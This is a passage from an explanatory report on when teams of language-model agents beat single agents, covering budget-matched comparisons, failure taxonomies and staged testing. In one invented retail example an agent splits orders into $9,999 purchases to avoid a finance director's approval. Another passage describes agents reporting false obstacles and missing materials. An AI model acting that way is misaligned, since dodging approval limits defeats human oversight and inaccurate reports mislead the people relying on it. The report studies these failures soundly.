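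Cognition has also begun to let a manager agent divide larger projects among several Devins, which goes beyond the single-writer rule. Yan reports that managers give overly detailed instructions for unfamiliar code, that agents wrongly assume others have certain information, and that workers do not automatically report discoveries that should change another worker's task.

Cursor's SQLite test, three months after Yan's revision, shows that many agents can write in parallel and still produce a working program. Cursor also found the problem that concerned Yan, implicit decisions, so the test does not refute his argument. In what Cursor calls "split-brain design", two planners unknowingly build the same function in different places and in different ways. The old system divided the database program into 54 packages, three of them for the same query language, SQL. In one configuration it wrote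 64,305 lines of code, while the new system wrote 9,908.

The new system makes agents write their design decisions into shared documents. Code that depends on a decision cites the document, and the compiler checks that the reference is valid. This turns some hidden assumptions into text that other agents can read and dispute. The compiler can confirm that a document exists, but not that the code follows it, and an agent can record only the decisions it knows it is making. The SQLite project also had a precise manual and millions of test questions with known answers. A game's style has neither, so a person or another agent would have to look at the bird and the background together to notice that they do not match.

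## When dividing the work improves the result

Reviews, merges and shared design documents use time and tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task. Dividing the work improves the result only if the gains outweigh this overhead.

### What a team can gain and lose

A team can outperform a single agent in four main ways:

- Parallel search: several workers try different sources or solutions at once. If one attempt has a 30 per cent chance of finding the answer and the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 65.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³).
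- Specialisation: each worker has only the instructions and tools for its own part, or runs on a model that is good at it.
- Fresh context: a worker starts without a long history that might distract it.
- Independent checking: a reviewer that did not produce the work is more likely to notice its faults.

None of these gains is certain. If all three workers run the same search, their chance of success stays at 30 per cent. Having one right answer among three also helps little if nobody can tell which one it is.

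When agents divide a task, they write and read messages, duplicate some work, lose details in summaries, and spend time waiting. Suppose a task takes one agent 25 minutes. An orchestrator might split it in two minutes, three workers might spend ten minutes each on their parts, and the orchestrator might need three minutes to merge the results. The team finishes in 15 minutes but does 35 minutes of work. If the results are equally good, the better choice depends on whether the user is short of time or money.

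### What a fair comparison requires

A team of agents may outperform a single agent because it has better information. If the team can search the web and the single agent cannot, the team's better result is weak evidence that dividing the work helped. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes up an argument by Ao and colleagues that no experiment can separate the effect of information from the effect of dividing the work if the systems differ in both. Both systems therefore need the same tools and data.

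Prompts also affect the comparison. If engineers spend weeks on the instructions for a team of agents and write one line for the single agent, any difference in results mostly reflects the difference in effort. Using the same wording for both only partly solves this, because a prompt may suit one arrangement better than the other.

Computation is the hardest to equalise. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gives an example in *PACE*, using results from Choi and colleagues (2025). A single agent that answered once was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average. A simple vote among five agents' first answers raised the average to 74.7 per cent, but a debate among the five then lowered it to 71.5 per cent.

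Even that vote used fewer tokens than the debate. For an equal comparison, let a prompt contain c tokens and an answer ℓ tokens. If K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round each reads the K − 1 other answers from the round before, the debate uses KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. One independent answer uses c + ℓ tokens, so the same budget pays for

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1) · ℓ/(c + ℓ)

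independent answers. With five agents, three rounds, 600-token prompts and 200-token answers, k = 15 + 40 × 0.25 = 25. The fair opponent for this debate is therefore a vote among 25 answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates of this size with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, they scored 56.7 per cent on a test of academic knowledge and used 19,571 tokens. A vote among 16 answers scored 58.1 per cent with 13,982 tokens, although the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

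When researchers compare a team of agents with a single agent or a vote among independent answers, the computation budgets rarely match exactly, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for unequal budgets. The team deserves credit for a gain only if the alternative had at least as much computation. If an alternative with no more computation did as well, researchers can conclude that the team brought no gain. They also have to choose in advance which resource to equalise, because tokens, money, elapsed time, independent answers and tool calls cannot all be equal at once. For example, a team with the same token budget as a single agent may still finish sooner.

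Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these distinctions to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline, such as a vote. The team's lead disappeared against that baseline in 53 of them. Across 474 comparisons with stronger baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74 per cent. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures do not describe the field as a whole.

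### Six benchmarks and five architectures

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind. They compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, usually of three workers. They tested these five architectures on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine models ran on four of the benchmarks, but only eight ran on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. In total, they tested 260 configurations.

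The table shows average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
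| Terminal-Bench | Work on a command line | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting plans in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, so the type of task is more informative to a designer than the average. The figure appears to be a simple mean over four teams and six benchmarks. If so, it would be about −15 per cent without the financial tasks and about +10 per cent without PlanCraft.

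### Why finance and crafting differ

Kim and colleagues examined logs from the two extremes. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the task among three workers. One researched the recipe, although the lookup was instantaneous. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did anything necessary, and the team also spent tokens on messages.

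In the financial example, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and kept moving from source to source without covering enough of them. A centralised team assigned regulation and news to one worker, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Each worker could search in depth because it did not need the others' results.

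These logs illustrate the explanation but don't prove it, since the researchers chose them after seeing the scores. The independent teams, whose workers exchanged no messages, are better evidence. They gained 57 per cent on the financial tasks, about 70 per cent of the centralised team's gain. So most of the benefit seems to have come from having several agents search, and a smaller part from coordinating them.

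Extra computation may explain some of this benefit. Kim and colleagues state that they gave every architecture the same budget, but they allowed a single agent at most ten steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them (three each in up to five rounds), not counting the orchestrator's. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same overall success rates, 46.6 and 46.3 per cent, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

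Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the teams' losses on PlanCraft still count, because the teams lost despite having more computation. Their gains on finance are less certain, because the extra computation may explain them. A fair test would also give the single agent 45 steps, or let it work through each question several times and combine the results.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues mainly advise designers that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is plausible because a team can improve less on an agent that already succeeds often, while the overhead of using a team remains.

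The number comes from a regression, an equation that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. If P is the single agent's score and n the number of agents, the two relevant terms are

(0.040 − 0.236P) · log(1 + n).

More agents help while the bracketed term is positive, so the threshold is P = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 per cent. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

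Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the effect their most robust finding, and report a p-value of 0.004 after allowing for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. But that p-value is for the term containing only the single agent's score, which shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks that single agents also do well on. The term that produces the threshold has a p-value of 0.105 in the same analysis, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

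Kim and colleagues also report that the rule was right in 94 per cent of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, or 15 of 16, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give this number if the best score among the four teams is used, which favours the teams because the scores are noisy. With the average of the four teams, the rule is right in 13 of 16. Each benchmark used only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points, and three of the gains that the rule predicted were only one task each.

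*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the threshold on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The 2026 paper found that teams lost to single agents or at best tied where the rule predicts a gain. The largest loss it lists was 28 points, for GPT-5 mini on the retail tasks, and about four-fifths of that loss came from runs that used up their computing allowance before finishing. A low score for a single agent therefore leaves room for improvement, but a team still needs a task it can divide and enough computation to finish.

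### Choosing an architecture by equation

The full equation identified the best architecture in 87 per cent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it. Choosing at random among the five architectures would be right 20 per cent of the time, and an equation based only on the model's capability was right 54 per cent. But the held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the equation had already been fitted to other results on the same tasks.

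It did worse when Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. Each time it selected the hybrid team and predicted a score of 56 per cent. The hybrid teams scored 39, 44 and 40 per cent, while the best teams, all centralised or decentralised, scored 48 to 50. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team also did worse than the single agent, which scored 45. The best team beat the single agent with all three models, by 3 to 14 points.

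Measurements of how the agents coordinated added little to the predictions. An equation with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained about 36 per cent of the variation in results it had not been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.360). Adding the coordination measures, the single agent's score and their combinations raised R² to 0.373 but increased the number of parameters from 4 to 20. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, was slightly better for the shorter equation (−238.8, against −236.3 for the longer one).

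Each coordination measure also had only one value per architecture, the same on every benchmark. With just five values per measure, it is hard to determine from an equation whether a hybrid team does badly because of its messages, its length or something else.

The finding about tools has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams lose the most performance on tasks with many tools, but each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, so the effect of tools is hard to separate from everything else about the benchmark. After they allowed for this, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205. The sign of the coefficient also seems to contradict their conclusion. Read literally, it means that efficient systems, above all the single agent, lose their advantage as the number of tools increases. Decentralised teams improved results on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and worsened them on Terminal-Bench,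 which has two.

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors, estimated from the tokens in the logs, measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor for failed tasks is far smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3. Comparing failure rates derived from the overall success rates gives 1.18 (0.630/0.534) for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones, relative to a single agent. In the regression, the log-based factor had no significant effect by itself, but it did in combination with the single agent's score. Failure rates are the better basis for choosing between architectures, because independent teams did not fail nearly 17 times as often as a single agent.

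### The size and make-up of a team

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) tested the effect of changing only the number of agents. The experiments used one to eight copies of the same model, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read everything the others had written. The first agent then gave the final answer. The models were small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

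Adding agents generally reduced the small models' accuracy, while the large models' accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall. In one test of logical reasoning, the large Llama model was 27 points less accurate with eight agents than with one, but accuracy fell less on questions that mainly require facts.

Larger teams also had much more to read. To check whether length alone caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded the history with neutral text to the same length for every team. The large Qwen model's score in abstract algebra rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 with four, but still fell to 64.7 with eight. This suggests that the content of the extra messages caused some of the decline.

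The evidence for a general law is weaker. Each subject had 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the drop from four agents to eight was four answers out of 51. They also restricted their law to systems in which at least two sizes of team did as well as a single agent. This excluded systems that only got worse as agents were added, so it partly guaranteed a peak above one agent. Kim and colleagues also found peaks, at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash and at a smaller number for decentralised teams with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best size evidently depends on the model, so designers have to find it by testing.

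Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one team. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families, but these differences are small for a test of 100 tasks. Anthropic's research system uses its stronger model as the lead agent. Mixing models may save money, but centralised mixed teams in the experiment scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

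### When each agent has different information

Tran and Kiela argue that messages can add information only when agents start with different data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these.

Agents that discussed the choice were right 18.2 per cent of the time. A vote among agents with the same partial views used almost the same number of tokens and was right only 1 per cent of the time. This difference is not clear evidence that communication helps, because random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and agents that received irrelevant messages from other tasks scored 24.8 per cent. A single agent with all the criteria scored 92.5 per cent and used 777 tokens, about one-thirtieth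 as many as the discussion.

The agents mostly failed to say what they knew. In just 6 per cent of the tasks, every agent mentioned both of its private criteria. The agents again ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger model would probably share more. Still, a designer who can put all the evidence into one context should try that first.

### Comparisons on newer models

Later comparisons at equal computation do not all agree. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares voting, self-correction, debate and mixture of agents, a method in which models write drafts and another model call combines them. It concludes that teams with well-chosen settings are more efficient than single agents, and that mixture of agents is usually best. But in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, mixture of agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens.

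Whether a team beats a single agent can depend on the model. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared teams of three with single agents on competition mathematics, under the same limit on model calls. With gpt-oss-120b, the team beat the single agent. With gemma-4-31B-it, the team did significantly worse than the single agent, whether or not its members had assigned roles.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A program rewrote the instructions for both, with the same limit on model calls for each. All roles ran on one small model. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team solved 76.9 per cent and the single agent 75.4, a difference of two tasks. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task in the final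 test. The copies of the model did not become specialists in their roles. The program had left the planner's and critic's special instructions empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision.

Controlled results for frontier models are rarer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 forecasting questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. They kept the tools, prompt template and maximum length of each output the same and switched off web search. They reported the total computation but did not hold it constant. No difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. A hundred questions may be too few to reveal moderate differences.

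*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of ten roles at planning power stations, batteries and grids. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked both ways on ten scenarios across five electricity systems. All forty plans met the physical limits and the carbon budget. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent's plan was cheaper in seven scenarios and tied with the team's in three. With Opus 5.5, the team's plan was cheaper in three scenarios, the single agent's in two, and they tied in five.

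The costs never differed by more than 0.3 per cent between the single agent and the team, although in one scenario for the American Midwest a difference of 0.18 per cent amounted to about $86 million a year. A team had little room to help on this task because the agents set limits on what could be built, and conventional optimisation software then found the cheapest system within those limits.

### Large projects without a comparison

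The projects that attract the most attention are much larger than these tests. In July 2026, about fifty workflows running in parallel ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler are similar projects. Such projects can show that a team can complete a kind of work, how long it takes and which problems arise. A test of a few minutes cannot show whether agents will still work together after several days.

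The port of Bun cannot show that dividing the work caused its success. That would require a second port by a single agent with the same model, tests and budget, and preferably several attempts with each setup. The number of workflows does not measure the benefit either, because it does not show how much work they repeated or how much time people spent helping them. A port is also a favourable task because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, as the manual and tests did in Cursor's SQLite project. Companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, so even a collection of such cases would give too good an impression.

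*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on smaller software projects, both as a single agent and with permission to start subagents. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the version with subagents scored 95.5 to the single agent's 90.7, but cost 3.1 times as much. On another benchmark, NL2Repo, the version with subagents scored lower than the single agent, 90.5 to 94.4, and cost 1.4 times as much. Running the subagents on Haiku, a smaller model, lowered the NL2Repo score further, to 88.0.

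Each combination of task and arrangement had only one run, so a repeat could change either result. In four runs, the session ended while subagents were still working because the main agent had finished its turn, so some of their work never reached the final program. A better rule for ending the session could fix this coordination fault.

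## Why reliable components can form an unreliable system

When a session ends before its subagents have finished, the final program can be faulty even if every subagent did its own part well. Small error rates in the components can also make the whole system unreliable. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each depending on the one before, and the components get each step right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 steps succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Patel and colleagues calculate that at 99 per cent accuracy per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time.

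Suppose a checker examines each result before the next step begins and repairs 80 per cent of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and the 20-step task succeeds in 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, of cases.

These figures depend on four assumptions:

- One wrong step ruins the task. If later steps can correct some mistakes, the true success rates are higher.
- Errors at different steps are independent. They may instead cluster in difficult tasks. If accuracy per step is 99 per cent in half the tasks and 91 per cent in the other half, the average is still 95 per cent, but 48 per cent of tasks succeed without a checker. Errors that cluster in this way make a chain more reliable, although they make a vote less reliable.
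- The checker leaves correct work alone. If it spoils 1 per cent of correct results, the success rate falls from 82 to 67 per cent.
- The checker is equally likely to catch every error.

### Checkers with shared blind spots

The last assumption is doubtful when the worker and the checker run on the same model. If the model learned an outdated tax rule in training, the worker may apply the rule and the checker may approve the result. Giving the checker a fresh context keeps the worker's reasoning from influencing it, but both still have the same training.

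Suppose half of the worker's errors come from such blind spots. The checker catches none of these and 80 per cent of the rest, so it catches 40 per cent overall. The error rate per step is then 3 per cent, and the 20-step task succeeds 54 per cent of the time. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little:

| Checkers | Success with no shared blind spots | Success if half the errors are in shared blind spots |
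|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| One | 82% | 54% |
| Two | 96% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% |

The table assumes that each new checker catches 80 per cent of the detectable errors that the others missed. The last column cannot exceed 60 per cent because 2.5 per cent of steps contain an error that none of the checkers can detect. A different kind of checker, such as a program that looks up the current tax rate, could find some of these errors because it does not depend on what the model learned.

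### Improvements that make the system worse

These calculations treat each component's accuracy as fixed, but it also depends on what the component receives from the others. Suppose a perception module reports every distance two metres too short. A planning module trained on these reports learns to compensate by braking two metres later. If engineers then correct the perception module without retraining the planner, the vehicle stops two metres too late.

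Retraining the planner would solve this problem, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes a component v better on its own test but makes some downstream component w worse, even after engineers retrain everything that depends on v. If ℓ is the error on a component's test and v′ and w′ are the new versions, then ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w).

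To explain how this can happen, they divide the avoidable error of the downstream component w into three parts:

- Upstream error is the error that would remain even with the best possible version of w, because of what v passes on. Suppose v learns to separate cats from dogs and improves by representing all dogs alike. A component that uses this representation to distinguish breeds will then do worse.
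- Approximation error arises because w can only learn rules of a certain type. If w can only separate two groups with a straight line, more accurate output from v may make its task harder, because the true boundary is curved.
- Estimation error arises because w learns from limited data. The new output may require a more complicated rule, and w may have too few examples to learn it.

An update is self-defeating if the increase in some of these errors outweighs any decrease in the others.

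When two components supply information to a third, improving one of them can also make the whole system less accurate. Suppose a vehicle passes 100 objects, of which 40 are pedestrians. A heat detector marks all 40 pedestrians and 30 warm engines, so it is right about 70 objects. A shape detector marks all the pedestrians and 20 signposts, so it is right about 80. A third component accepts an object as a pedestrian only if both detectors mark it, and is right about all 100. If engineers replace the heat detector with a copy of the shape detector, the accuracy of that part rises from 70 to 80 per cent. But the third component's accuracy falls from 100 to 80 per cent, because it now receives the same information twice. Retraining the third component cannot help, because neither detector now distinguishes a pedestrian from a signpost. Wu and colleagues describe the general form of this case,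 and another in which two components make opposite errors that the third has learned to use.

### The vehicle-detection experiment

Wu and colleagues tested a system that could form part of a self-driving vehicle. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. A depth component compares the images and estimates each point's disparity, which is the number of pixels it shifts between them. The point's distance equals C divided by its disparity, where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. A simple program converts the disparities into a three-dimensional point cloud, and two learned detectors use this cloud and the images to find cars and pedestrians.

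The researchers trained the original depth component to reduce errors in distance and the new one to reduce errors in disparity. Training on distance puts more weight on far objects, because the same error in disparity changes their estimated distance more. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, and an error of one pixel changes the result by about a quarter of a metre. A disparity of 10 pixels means 40 metres, and the same error changes the result by about 4 metres.

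Wu and colleagues judged the depth component by its average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21 pixels. They then retrained detectors of two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and measured their average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Original depth | New depth | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
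| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

These scores are for locating objects in three dimensions. When the researchers scored positions as seen from above, the last detector also did worse with the new depth component, falling from 50.49 to 48.29.

The new component's disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 pixels within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that, a trade-off that the average did not show. Most cars were relatively far away, so the car detectors received worse information.

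This does not explain the result for pedestrians, because the test included only those within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, which also included distant pedestrians. The new depth component made these pedestrians' point clouds noisier, and the detectors had more trouble learning what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new component raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20 with Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 with Frustum PointNet.

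The losses for cars were only about one point, and with perfect depth information all four detectors gained about 20 points or more. Better depth estimates therefore help when they are better at every distance. An update is risky when it raises average accuracy by giving up accuracy that another component needs. Engineers who compared the errors by distance might have predicted the loss for cars, but probably not the worse detection of nearby pedestrians.

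Training all the components together could prevent some of these losses, but Wu and colleagues explain that this is often impractical because a cloud provider may own one component, engineers may retrain another every few hours, and a single component may supply thousands of others. They suggest restricting the form of a component's output, for example by calibrating its probabilities, so that updates to it are less disruptive to the components that use it.

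A related problem occurs when language-model agents can consult a stronger model during a task. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that, on software repairs, agents often ignored the advice when they did not decide when to consult. Better timing therefore removed one bottleneck and exposed another, the agent's failure to use the advice. Agents ignored advice much less often on a second benchmark, τ²-bench. Ignored advice is a milder problem than a self-defeating improvement, because it wastes the consultation but need not make the result worse.

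### Components that meet their own targets

A system can also fail when each component does well by its own measure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* gives an invented example of a retailer with two agents. One tries to keep every product in stock, and the other tries to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. The first orders three months of extra stock, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks every order as critical. The second requires the finance director's approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

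The retailer loses its bulk discounts and ends up with too much of some products and too little of others, although both agents meet their targets. Testing the agents separately would not reveal the problem, since neither behaves this way without the other. Better performance by either agent would not solve it, because their targets conflict.

### Fourteen ways in which agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known attempt to classify failures in teams of language-model agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers collected more than 1,600 traces, or full records of runs, from seven software frameworks for building such teams. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance.

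The researchers developed the categories by studying 150 traces, and six experts took part in the annotation. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately gave mostly the same labels. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection. In a test, its labels matched the experts' labels 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

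| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
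| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking nothing, or only part of the result | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of all runs. A team that fails half as often may have the same shares.

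The teams failed 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks. These rates come from benchmarks with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call them failure rates "in production". These rates are weak evidence of how often a current business system fails.

MAST's categories also do not cover every kind of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 65 types, and found that 63 per cent of the failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. A closer inspection of 50 failures put that share at 78 per cent, but it agreed with the broader mapping on only 36 of the 50, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. MAST makes finer distinctions among failures of coordination, while the newer taxonomy also covers problems with building and maintaining the software.

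### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair without changing the underlying model. They rewrote the agents' instructions and changed how the agents were connected.

They tested both repairs on ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. The new instructions gave the chief executive the final say on when a discussion ended, and raised the success rate on ProgramDev, a set of programming tasks, from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. The new topology sent work back for revision until the reviewing agent had no more objections, up to a fixed limit, and raised the success rate to 40.6 per cent. These figures would correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved 89.6 per cent of problems, the repairs raised the score to only 90.3 and 91.5 per cent.

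The researchers tested AG2, another framework, on a set of mathematical problems. When the agents ran on GPT-4, better instructions raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent, while a new topology with a separate verifier reached only 85.50 per cent. With GPT-4o, accuracy was about 89 per cent with either change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the work as showing that better prompts helped only to a limited extent and that changing the structure helped more. That fits ChatDev but not AG2 with GPT-4. The results do suggest that part of the failure rate comes from how designers arrange a team, since the same model did better in a different arrangement. Even so, the best version of ChatDev failed more than half of the ProgramDev tasks.

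### Whether better models remove these failures

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not eliminate the failures in MAST. They compare a team of agents with a human organisation, which can fail through bad structure even if its members are capable.

The data behind the taxonomy cannot show whether a better model would prevent these failures, because the taxonomy records what went wrong, and one failure mode can have several causes. An agent may repeat a completed step because the software removed that step from its context, which a better model could not prevent, or because the model overlooked the step in a long history, which a better model might avoid.

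Some newer evidence supports the conjecture:

- *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label traces from three later models. Incorrect checking occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 83 per cent with Kimi K2 and 94 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. It also occurred in 14, 43 and 50 per cent of the successful runs. The differences suggest that the choice of model matters, but none of the three models avoided the problem.
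- According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the main failures in OpenRCA, a test of finding the causes of faults in cloud systems, remained present in weaker and stronger models alike.
- The same work reports that on SWE-QA, a benchmark about software, losses in the handover between agents accounted for 41.8 per cent of one team's failures. A stronger checker could not recover evidence that never reached it.

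*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. It used some of the strongest available models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private files and tools, and could reach the others only through messages. The researchers found no case in which an agent consulted a source again to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only when the rules of the exchange required it.

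In one example, an agent said it could not access the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched the pages with a script. Other agents accepted such statements and stopped trying. In another example, a lead agent reported that an expert's statement and a data file had not been provided, but both were on the computers of agents it had never contacted.

Noticing a contradiction did not always help either. A merchant told a shopping agent that a product would be back in stock in 18 days, but the agent also received a warehouse list that showed units available. It noted the conflict but still gave up on the purchase. In debates, Pitre and colleagues found a similar failure to act on corrections.

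These results are strong evidence that capable models do not check one another by default. They are weaker evidence about MAST, because the teams in MAST worked for a single user and could often see the same files. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied largely on automated labels and claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. None of these studies repeated the original MAST tasks on the same seven frameworks with current models. The conjecture is therefore well supported for checking and handovers, but it is still unknown how many of the repeated steps and forgotten histories would disappear with a better model.

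### Testing in stages

Because failures can arise between components, the components also need to be tested together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, covers systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. It recommends testing in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last.

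| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents act in a virtual environment | Failures that need long periods, real data or the full set of tools |
| Sandbox | The agents work under realistic conditions, cut off from live systems | Events that the designers did not reproduce |
| Pilot | A few agents do real work under close supervision | Coordination failures that the supervisors prevent |
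| Full use with monitoring | Software and people watch for known failures and signs of new ones | Harm that occurs before anyone notices |

If the results of two stages differ, the organisation should find out why before it continues. For example, a team of purchasing agents might meet every deadline in a pilot because employees resolve disputes between the agents, but stall in full use, when fewer employees are watching.

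### Simulation

A simulation runs the agents the organisation intends to use, with the same models, instructions and tools, in an artificial environment. The test has to run over many steps because each agent reacts to its history. The two retail agents would look harmless in a test that stopped after the first order.

Chance also affects each run, so testers have to repeat the simulation from the same starting point. They can still miss rare failures. If a system fails in 3 per cent of runs, a test of 100 independent runs will show no failures about 5 per cent of the time.

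The Gradient Institute suggests multiplying the failure rate measured in simulation by a safety factor, to allow for differences between the simulation and real use. If agents fail in 2 per cent of simulated runs and testers choose a factor of 3, they should plan for a failure rate of 6 per cent. Testers choose the factor by judgement, and it gives no protection against a failure that never appeared in the simulation, because multiplying a rate of zero gives zero.

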